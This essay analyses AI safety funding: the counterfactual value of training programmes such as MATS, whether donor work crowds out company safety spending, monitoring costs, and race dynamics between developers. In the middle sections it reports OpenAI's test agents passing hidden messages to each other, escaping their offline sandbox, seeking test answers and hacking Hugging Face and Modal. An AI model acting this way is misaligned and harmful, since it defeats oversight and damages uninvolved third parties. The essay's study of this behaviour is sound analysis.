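In MATS's survey of its alumni, 78 per cent of respondents were working on alignment or AI control, but 29 per cent were doing so as independent researchers, without a job at a safety organisation. Only 72 people replied, 46 per cent of the alumni surveyed, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to reply.

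MATS is also unusually selective. If 78 per cent of 2,000 graduates found new safety work, they would add 1,560 people in a year, more than the entire 2025 count. Other programmes must be placing far fewer people, or many of their graduates must already have been in the field. The total also counts some people more than once. More than a fifth of the roughly 650 alumni whose profiles Chris Clay collected for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* had done at least one other fellowship.

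None of these figures measures how many people would have become safety researchers without the training. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might otherwise have done, 24 per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent said the same work with a mentor, and 21 per cent said a job at a technology company outside alignment. Participants could give several answers, so these groups may overlap, but at least 24 per cent might have done alignment research anyway.

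In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining those two answers makes the figure hard to interpret, because "possibly" could mean a 5 per cent chance. Even if a paper would not have existed without MATS, its author might still have stayed in the field.

A later MATS survey asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned better skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Better skills let a person do more research, whereas a stronger CV may only help them get a job that another good candidate would have taken. A stronger CV can also help an employer find the right person sooner. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

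Thomas-Walters checked 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. She also points out that a placement adds a researcher only if the graduate would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. If the first condition is true of half of placements and the second of 40 per cent, and the two are unrelated, one placement in five adds a researcher.

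Her proposed test, like the study of British lottery grants, compares applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. It would check which of them are working full-time on safety eighteen months later. Most programmes already score their applicants, so the test would be cheap, though several programmes would need to pool their data to get enough cases. But the comparison could mislead if the two groups compete for the same jobs. If graduates took 20 jobs that the rejected applicants would otherwise have got, the programme would look very effective without having added anyone to the field. Evaluators would also need to ask employers whether they would otherwise have left those jobs empty.

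Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get the strongest people into safety work as quickly as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. That is a reasonable aim if advanced AI is only a few years away. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had studied MATS in detail but hadn't published the results. Other donors therefore can't tell whether those studies made up for the missing comparison group.

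An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme, made the more modest estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. It put the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher, and even the higher figure is a small fraction of a researcher's annual salary. The estimate depends on judging what participants would have done without the camp, and it doesn't include the cost of employing them afterwards.

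Training may add more to the field through the few people who start organisations than through those who fill existing jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, said the organisation would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus said that something like their research programme would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. New organisations create jobs for later graduates, but they also need experienced staff, whom they may hire from existing groups.

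Company programmes can also be a way to recruit staff. More than 40 per cent of the first group of Anthropic's safety fellows later joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. Anthropic might have hired some of them without the programme. Even so, the fellows' research can be valuable. Anthropic says that one fellow's method for quickly blocking new ways round a model's safeguards became a key part of the company's defences.

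### Whether AI agents can loosen the limit

If AI agents can do some of the research, a funder can buy computing power instead of competing for scarce researchers. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, the foundation might spend $3 million of its $6 million on salaries and the rest on agents. Pay would then rise by about 10 per cent instead of 19, and the field would gain about 5 researchers instead of 9. This would be the better choice if the agents produced more research than the 4 extra researchers the field would otherwise have gained.

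Resolution's plans depend heavily on automating research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI's alignment team had concentrated on building up the field, whereas Resolution would rely more on machines. He expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments because a proof gives a clear test of success. Resolution cites AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, as a sign that such work is now possible.

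Alignment research also involves deciding which theorems would matter for a real AI system. A correct proof can rest on an assumption that the system doesn't meet, and Resolution warns that mistakes of judgement can be very hard to catch. In June 2026 it thought models still judged such questions much less well than the best human researchers, and it was not confident that automation would work in time.

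Agents would therefore ease the shortage of labour for routine work before they eased the shortage of experienced people. If a senior researcher can properly check ten projects a year, paying for a hundred won't produce ten times as much reliable research. It may make that researcher more valuable to every laboratory with a large computing budget and push senior pay up further. If better models can do the checking too, the shortage of experienced people will matter much less.

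Beginners could lose out in the meantime. They often learn by running experiments and working through proofs under supervision, the tasks laboratories are most likely to give to AI agents. A funder that pays only for computing and senior staff might get more research this year but leave the field with fewer experienced people later. Resolution suggests creating positions for young researchers with their own ideas, similar to postdoctoral posts at universities. Other organisations would have to provide most of these positions, since Resolution doesn't plan to take on beginners itself.

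## Safety work that AI companies would pay for anyway

Frontier developers compete with safety funders for researchers, and they have commercial reasons to want much of what those researchers produce. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files costs its maker sales, and a serious accident can bring lawsuits and stricter laws. A donor who funds research into preventing such accidents may be paying for work that a very rich company would have funded itself.

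### The commercial argument

The case for expecting full crowding out rests on four claims:

1. Safety work makes money for a company by protecting its reputation and helping it avoid lawsuits and regulation.
2. The company keeps buying safety work until an extra dollar would earn more if it went into making its models more capable.
3. Outside researchers produce work that the company can use instead of its own.
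4. The company then spends less on safety and puts the savings into something else, probably more capable models.

Suppose the first $100 million a company spends on safety work each year pays for itself and anything beyond that loses money. If outsiders supply $10 million worth of the same work, the company will buy only $90 million, so r is −1. Unlike the two donors in the earlier example, a company that cares only about profit has no reason to spend any of the $10 million it saves on more safety work.

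If r is −1 and the outside work is as good as the company's own, the formula for net value reduces to a, the value of what the company does with the money it saves. If it uses the money to build dangerous systems faster, a is negative and the grant does harm. The harm is probably small, since a few million dollars would speed a developer up very little.

OpenAI's records suggest that a developer can quickly find other uses for spare resources. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and in one week the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent. But other models received extra chips equal to about 85 per cent of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Some of the work on those other models may have been safety research, and restricting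 a model is different from saving money on safety.

The argument applies to jobs as well as grants. If a company would have hired someone else to do the same work, a researcher who takes the job adds only the difference in quality between their work and the other person's. That difference could matter, because a researcher who worries about severe risks may reject a quick fix that makes a deceptive model look safe. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects to such jobs altogether. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that working at a leading AI company could be the best career step for some people.

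Companies probably don't buy all the safety work that would pay for itself, because they can underestimate a danger. Research that exposes it may lead them to spend more. Accidents can also harm people outside the company, so even a well-informed company will spend less on safety than society would want. Donors can add a lot by funding work beyond what companies would pay for.

### When research makes safety cheaper

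Outside research often makes safety measures cheaper, and companies may then use more of them. The argument also leaves out this possibility, because it treats outside research as a substitute for the company's own work.

Monitoring is a good example. OpenAI now uses automated systems to watch its models for signs of unauthorised behaviour. It estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Imagine a company that spends $1 billion a year running AI agents and monitors 40 per cent of that work at this price. A donor then spends $10 million developing a cheaper method:

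| Cost of monitoring | Share of work monitored | Company's monitoring bill | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (before the grant) | 40% | $80 million | – |
| 10% | 100% | $100 million | 2 |
| 5% | 100% | $50 million | −3 |

In the bottom row, the company monitors two and a half times as much work as before and spends $30 million less. An evaluator who looked only at r in dollars would prefer the method that costs twice as much.

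The shares in the table are invented, but cost seems to shape how companies monitor. OpenAI runs cheap detectors on every token (a word or part of a word) a model produces, and uses more expensive automated investigators only when the detectors find something suspicious. Before July 2026, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every run in which models used tools. It gives risk as the reason and doesn't mention cost, so its earlier practice is only weak evidence that cheaper methods would have led it to monitor more.

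### Company safety teams

The leading developers already had safety teams by 2023. That July OpenAI announced a much more ambitious one, Superalignment. It aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and the company promised it 20 per cent of its computing resources, as Shapira reported in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team.

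The team's two leaders left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into wider research groups. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had never kept its computing promise. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using the promised 20 per cent. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously.

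A simpler explanation is commercial. Superalignment was preparing for systems that didn't exist yet, so its research would earn little in 2024, while the same chips could improve products already on sale. If that is why the team lost out on chips, donors who funded similar research elsewhere probably displaced little company money.

The promise could have crowded out other funding. A donor who believed it in 2023 might have decided that research on controlling superintelligence no longer needed philanthropy. The field would then have lost the donor's money and not received the promised chips.

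OpenAI disbanded another group in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The group had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI. But OpenAI hadn't abandoned safety work. Less than ten days after Superalignment ended, Fortune reported that OpenAI had a new Safety and Security Committee, which was due to make recommendations to the full board after 90 days. OpenAI was still briefing the committee in July 2026.

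Companies now do a growing share of safety research, along with nonprofits that can move faster than universities, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Outsiders have only rough estimates of the companies' safety staff and spending. OpenAI's figure of 20 per cent for monitoring does little to improve these estimates, because OpenAI gives no dollar total. The monitoring also doesn't fulfil the 2023 promise, which was for research and covered the whole company's computing, because it is a running cost and the 20 per cent applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors.

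### AI control, from a grant to a company

Outside researchers can also develop methods that no company has asked for yet. AI control, Redwood Research's speciality, is the best-documented recent example of donor-funded expertise reaching a developer.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Redwood and METR then investigated why the models had misbehaved and published their own report. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) traces Redwood's part in the investigation to its $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

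OpenAI also worked with CrowdStrike, a commercial security firm, to check its understanding of the breach. If donors hadn't supported Redwood and METR, OpenAI could have asked a firm like CrowdStrike to study the models' behaviour too. But few commercial firms have spent years working out how to contain a model that is trying to get round its restrictions. Donor funding also gave the investigators income that didn't depend on the company they were investigating.

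The public record doesn't show that Redwood's research led OpenAI to build its monitoring system. The research and the system have similar aims, but OpenAI says monitoring has long been part of its model development. A researcher could look for stronger evidence of a link by asking the engineers which papers they used and when the project began.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Apollo and METR depended mainly on donations in 2023. Their donors may have saved OpenAI the fees it would otherwise have paid consultants for the same assessments, or they may have made possible scrutiny that it would otherwise have done without.

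### The warning-sign argument

Another argument is that visible failures worry companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. That effort makes failures rarer, and the worry fades. If donors prevent the failures first, these groups may never become worried enough to act.

A stronger version of this argument is that preventing small failures can be harmful. People can probably still contain the accidents that today's models can cause. A frightening accident now might persuade governments to agree on strict limits, while several years without one might leave them unprepared for models that could do irreversible damage. Some people who accept this argument would delay using AI control in companies until models are dangerous enough to need it.

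A simple example shows how much company spending a donor might displace. Suppose that a company would have ten accidents a year with no safety spending. Each $1 million of safety work prevents half an accident, and the company spends $2 million on safety for every accident that still happens. It will settle at $10 million of spending and five accidents. If a donor adds $4 million, the company will cut its own spending to $8 million and have four accidents, so r is −0.5. If the company instead spends $8 million per accident, r is −0.8.

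The donor's money is never completely wasted in this example. The company cuts its budget only because it has fewer accidents, and it has fewer accidents only because total safety spending has gone up. The weaker version of the argument can therefore show at most that a grant achieves less than it seems to. The stronger version also requires that the accidents would have led to something much more valuable than extra spending, such as an international treaty.

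Accidents also hurt people who had no say in the matter. At Hugging Face, the agents gained full control of at least one server and took some private data. *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (Moon, 2026) reported that they had already broken into an application that a customer was running on another cloud service, Modal. Nobody can choose how large the next accident will be, so a policy of allowing small accidents may also allow a large one.

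### What OpenAI did before and after the breach

The breach began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, for which the company had relaxed some safeguards. According to OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they left messages for each other in a shared software store, found a way online and looked for answers to the test. The hardest tasks seem to have driven much of this. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

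Smaller warnings had come earlier. The first message appeared on 12 May, and later that month one of OpenAI's teams noticed messages and unauthorized internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the software store offline. Security staff repaired it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The managers handling the outage didn't know that the agents had been communicating. Within days the agents had a new message board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

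OpenAI responded to these early failures with repairs but made no general change to how it tested its models. This weakens the hope that small accidents will prompt companies to prevent large ones. OpenAI might have responded more strongly if a monitoring system had explained the May messages to the right people.

Companies can also respond to failures that the public never sees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and built new tests based on what it had learned. Funding people to find failures inside companies may therefore increase safety effort without anyone outside being harmed.

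OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach was much larger. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

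Some of the August measures might have happened without any breach. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules for its own models that it first published in December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until safeguards were in place. OpenAI also told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

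The timing helps to separate the two causes, because the first restrictions came straight after the breach and before the Astra results. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI paused some training because of the breach and imposed further security restrictions because of Astra. The breach therefore almost certainly caused some extra safety effort, though nobody outside the company can say what it cost. The effort hasn't faded so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools.

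Similar incidents don't always have the same effect. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, but said it had no need to slow down (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Failures can also create public pressure only if the public hears about them. Another group of OpenAI's agents spent two months posting on a German wiki, which the company confirmed only in September, after evidence had emerged.

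It is too early to say whether the breach will produce good rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites it as a reason for governments to impose security requirements on developers. Companies also lobby against rules they dislike. A government acting in haste may adopt whichever proposal is ready, so policy work is more valuable before an accident than after one.

### The $1 billion for cyberdefence

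On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations such as water utilities, power companies, local governments and small banks defend themselves against hackers. The commitment came less than two months after the breach, but its details make it much weaker evidence that incidents drive spending than the timing suggests.

According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the $1 billion consists of subsidised access to the company's own cybersecurity tools, with training and technical support, rather than cash. OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months. If they used half of it, and each dollar's worth cost OpenAI 30 cents to provide, the company would spend $150 million, and it might also gain customers. About a week after the announcement, OpenAI offered verified government bodies one version of the same tools at half price, so the list price is a poor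 guide to what the access is worth.

OpenAI had other possible reasons for the offer besides the breach. The announcement cites the expected spread of AI-enabled attacks and doesn't mention the breach. OpenAI had launched the tools earlier in the year, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it had already been hiring for cyberdefence, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, which gave it a reason to show that it was helping defenders. It was also preparing to list its shares, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

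Still, the breach probably made the commitment larger or brought it forward. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman called the incident a watershed for cybersecurity. ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* that Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI in July for $100 million worth of computing power for cyberdefence. A separate $1 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation can't have been a response to the breach, because Fortune reported it in March.

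Even if the breach caused the whole commitment, the commitment would mostly help with a different problem. Better defences at a water company protect it from hackers, including those who use AI, but they don't stop OpenAI's agents from escaping a test or make those agents more likely to do what people intend. The monitoring and the training pause addressed what had gone wrong at OpenAI, so they are better evidence that an incident can increase spending on AI safety.

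### Work that neither argument counts against

Companies have little commercial reason to pay for research that will matter only for systems far more capable than today's. Resolution's theoretical work, for example, is unlikely to prevent an embarrassing accident next year, so it neither saves a developer much money nor hides a warning sign. The same is true of research into how countries could check that others are keeping to an AI treaty.

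Neither argument applies much to independent testing and investigation either. A company may want to know about its models' failures, but it has less reason to pay someone to publish them. Testers who do publish can make governments and customers more worried, which is the opposite of the effect described in the warning-sign argument. Policy work can help turn that worry into rules, though companies may respond by lobbying more.

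What companies will pay for changes over time. Ways of containing and monitoring AI agents had less obvious commercial value when Redwood began working on AI control, but OpenAI now has strong reasons to pay for them. A donor considering a new monitoring tool should ask how soon a developer would otherwise build it. If a developer would build it within three months, the grant brings it into use at most three months earlier, while a three-year lead could put it in place for several generations of models that would otherwise have gone without it.

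## Whether one developer's safety spending raises or lowers its rivals'

When one developer adopts a new safety measure, its competitors may feel they have to match it, or they may see a chance to get ahead while the first company is paying for it. Anthropic's founders bet that competitors would match it, a dynamic its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". If they were right, a donor who helps one company become safer also helps its rivals' customers.

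*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how one developer's safety work is supposed to influence its rivals. Rivals can use the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

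Unlike outsiders, Amodei has watched this happen, but he has an obvious stake in the conclusion. A company can also be interested in a practice without spending money on it.

### A model of two companies

Safety efforts are strategic complements if more effort by one company leads its rivals to do more, and strategic substitutes if it leads them to do less. Two restaurants on the same street may compete on hygiene, so a top rating for one makes the other clean its kitchen. But if one shop hires a night guard, the shop next door may get rid of its own.

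Suppose that each of two companies does some safety work regardless of its rival, written a, and then adjusts by b units for each unit the rival does:

s₁ = a₁ + b × s₂

s₂ = a₂ + b × s₁

If the first company independently decides to do one more unit, its rival changes its effort by b. The first company responds to that with another b², and so on. As long as b is between −1 and 1, the total change is:

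1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − b)

| b | First company | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 more | 0.67 more | 2 more |
| 0 | 1 more | No change | 1 more |
| −0.5 | 1.33 more | 0.67 less | 0.67 more |

The rival's change divided by the first company's is always b, so b is the response coefficient from the first company's point of view.

Complements magnify cuts as well as increases. If b is 0.5 and one company independently does one unit less, the total falls by 2 units. An industry in which everyone copies the leader therefore loses more safety work than the leader itself cuts.

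The total can also be misleading. When b is −0.5, total effort rises by 0.67, but the rival does less than before. If the rival was already the company most likely to cause a disaster, the world may be in more danger.

### What makes b positive or negative

Customers, insurers and regulators can make b positive by comparing companies. A bank choosing between two AI systems might ask one supplier for a safeguard that the other already offers. An insurer could charge the less careful company more, and a regulator could treat the best company's practice as the standard for everyone.

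Developers can also help their rivals by sharing methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. Once one company works out how to run such a test, others can copy the design. They may then do more testing while spending less on it, so b can be positive when it measures safety but negative when it measures dollars.

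Competition over speed can make b negative. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus its safety level wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

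Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, e is 0.5 and both teams know this. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its rival can win only by choosing a level below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the rival doesn't race.

If the leader raises its safety level to 0.5, the rival can win with a level just under 0.3. The rival prefers this to the 0.25 it would get by losing, so it races. The leader's extra caution therefore raises the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to just over 70 per cent. In general, the leader can raise its safety level as far as its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, without causing the rival to race. A bigger lead or less enmity therefore allows more safety.

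In the same model, b can also be positive. If the rival could guarantee that its level of caution would never fall below 0.3, the leader could raise its own to 0.5 without losing. Each team's caution would then make it easier for the other to be cautious.

Real developers release several AI systems a year and can lose customers after an accident, so they have more reason to match each other's safeguards than the teams in the model, which compete in a single race that one team wins outright. But the model fits better if a company expects its AI to start building much better AI, because a small lead could then become permanent.

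### How safety frameworks spread

The most public test of the race to the top has been safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what they will do if their models become dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic said the policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It also hoped that other companies would use the policy as a prototype.

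Other developers followed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with frameworks of their own. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund. Anthropic (2026) counts this as one of the policy's successes. It also says the principles behind these frameworks helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union, where governments have started to require developers to publish such frameworks.

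Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, however. It said that the donor-funded group ARC Evals (now METR) had originated the idea, and governments were also pushing companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading developers to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a third, held in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the month of the Paris summit. This timing suggests that the summits persuaded many companies to publish, even if Anthropic's example influenced what they wrote.

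### Copying a document and paying for safety

Writing a framework takes a small team a few months. Building the safeguards it describes costs much more, and holding back a profitable model can cost more still. The number of frameworks is therefore weak evidence that b is positive for spending.

Some evidence suggests that developers copy more expensive safety measures too. In May 2025 Anthropic began using the stricter safeguards its policy called for, including classifiers (automated filters) that block dangerous requests and answers about weapons. Anthropic says that some other companies have since introduced similar filters for biological weapons. But those companies' models were becoming more capable at about the same time, so they might have needed the filters anyway.

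OpenAI's slowdown over Astra in August 2026, which its framework required, is a better example. If OpenAI wrote a framework in 2023 partly because of Anthropic's example, Anthropic may have contributed to a costly decision three years later. But OpenAI had just dealt with the Hugging Face breach and might have slowed down without a framework.

Independent grades offer a broader test. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index asks outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices. Its July and December 2025 editions gave the three leading developers these overall grades:

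| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |

The two companies ranked behind Anthropic moved closer to its grade, as they would if b were positive. But the grades partly reward companies for publishing information, which takes little effort, and five months is a short time. Safety researchers worry most about keeping control of AI more capable than people, and no company got better than a D in either edition for its plans to do this. If companies were learning from each other, they weren't yet doing so on this problem.

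### How the promises weakened

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's policy already had a similar escape clause. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic extended it to cases in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its clause six months later. It may have reached the idea independently, but companies can copy rivals' escape clauses as well as their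 safety commitments.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It now presents some of its most demanding safeguards, such as protecting models from theft by hostile governments, as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, which is the danger in the race model. But Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its promise because of how it expected rivals to behave.

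The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic concluded that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. The new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

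Inconclusive tests also undermined Anthropic's hope that its thresholds would persuade others to act. By early 2026 its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to show that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high, so the results gave other companies and governments little reason to accept burdensome limits.

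The current policy says how Anthropic will respond to its competitors, which makes it unusually direct evidence about b:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while it still has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
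| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead resembles the leader's choice in the race model, where a team can use its lead to work on safety. The promise to match strong competitors depends on the least careful one, so if four out of five make their most capable models safe and the fifth doesn't, Anthropic doesn't have to match the four. The promise to copy a single rival's safeguard makes b positive even if other companies do nothing, but only for safeguards that are cheap enough.

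Williams and Freund describe the broader change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to promise a high level of future safeguards and reserve the right to go lower if others did. It now promises a lower level and says it will go higher if others do or if it has a clear lead. Under both policies its effort rises with its rivals', so b is positive. But the change lowered a, the effort Anthropic promises regardless of its rivals, and positive values of b can magnify that fall.

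Williams and Freund worry that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first, because Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already using and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. They also doubted that Anthropic would have kept the old promise to pause.

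OpenAI's later statements do not suggest that it followed Anthropic in weakening its safety commitments. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI described full safety cases as something it was building towards, so this too was an ambition and not yet a binding rule.

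### Letting outsiders in

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow the growth of their models' capabilities. The plan's first step was to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to employees', so they could check whether a company kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. By November, OpenAI had also arranged for four outside organisations to work inside the company.

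This looks like a race to the top in a practice that demands more than publishing a document, because outsiders with that much access could find embarrassing failures and they take up staff time. But OpenAI had its own reasons to invite them after the breach, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

OpenAI was also considering a slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Former researchers had issued public warnings and some employees had resigned. Amodei published the essay that weekend, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. The companies may have been influencing each other, but they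 were also reacting to the same alarming events that summer.

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 come close to a natural experiment. Security failures forced it to do more for safety, so a researcher could check whether rivals then did more or less. But rivals learned about the failures at the same time. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. If Anthropic became more careful for that reason, it was responding to OpenAI's accident rather than to OpenAI's extra safety work.

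### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep building AI without giving up human control. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

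OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress. Developers calculate it from the model's loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next:

perplexity = e^loss (where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a few days earlier, going back to the model behind the first ChatGPT.

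Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. In Kaplan's view, a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

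In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity might miss. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose 52 per cent as fast as scores at the frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the best models followed the same pattern, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

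The exchange is good evidence that b can be positive for disclosure. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Four days later Anthropic shared its own figures, though it may already have been preparing its reply. Amodei's theory relies on public comparisons like Kokotajlo's.

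*Racing to the Precipice* gives a reason to be careful about such openness. In its model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it must give up to win. The same information is useful once companies have agreed on a limit, since they can't keep to one without measuring progress. Publishing the scores before then creates the risk without that benefit.

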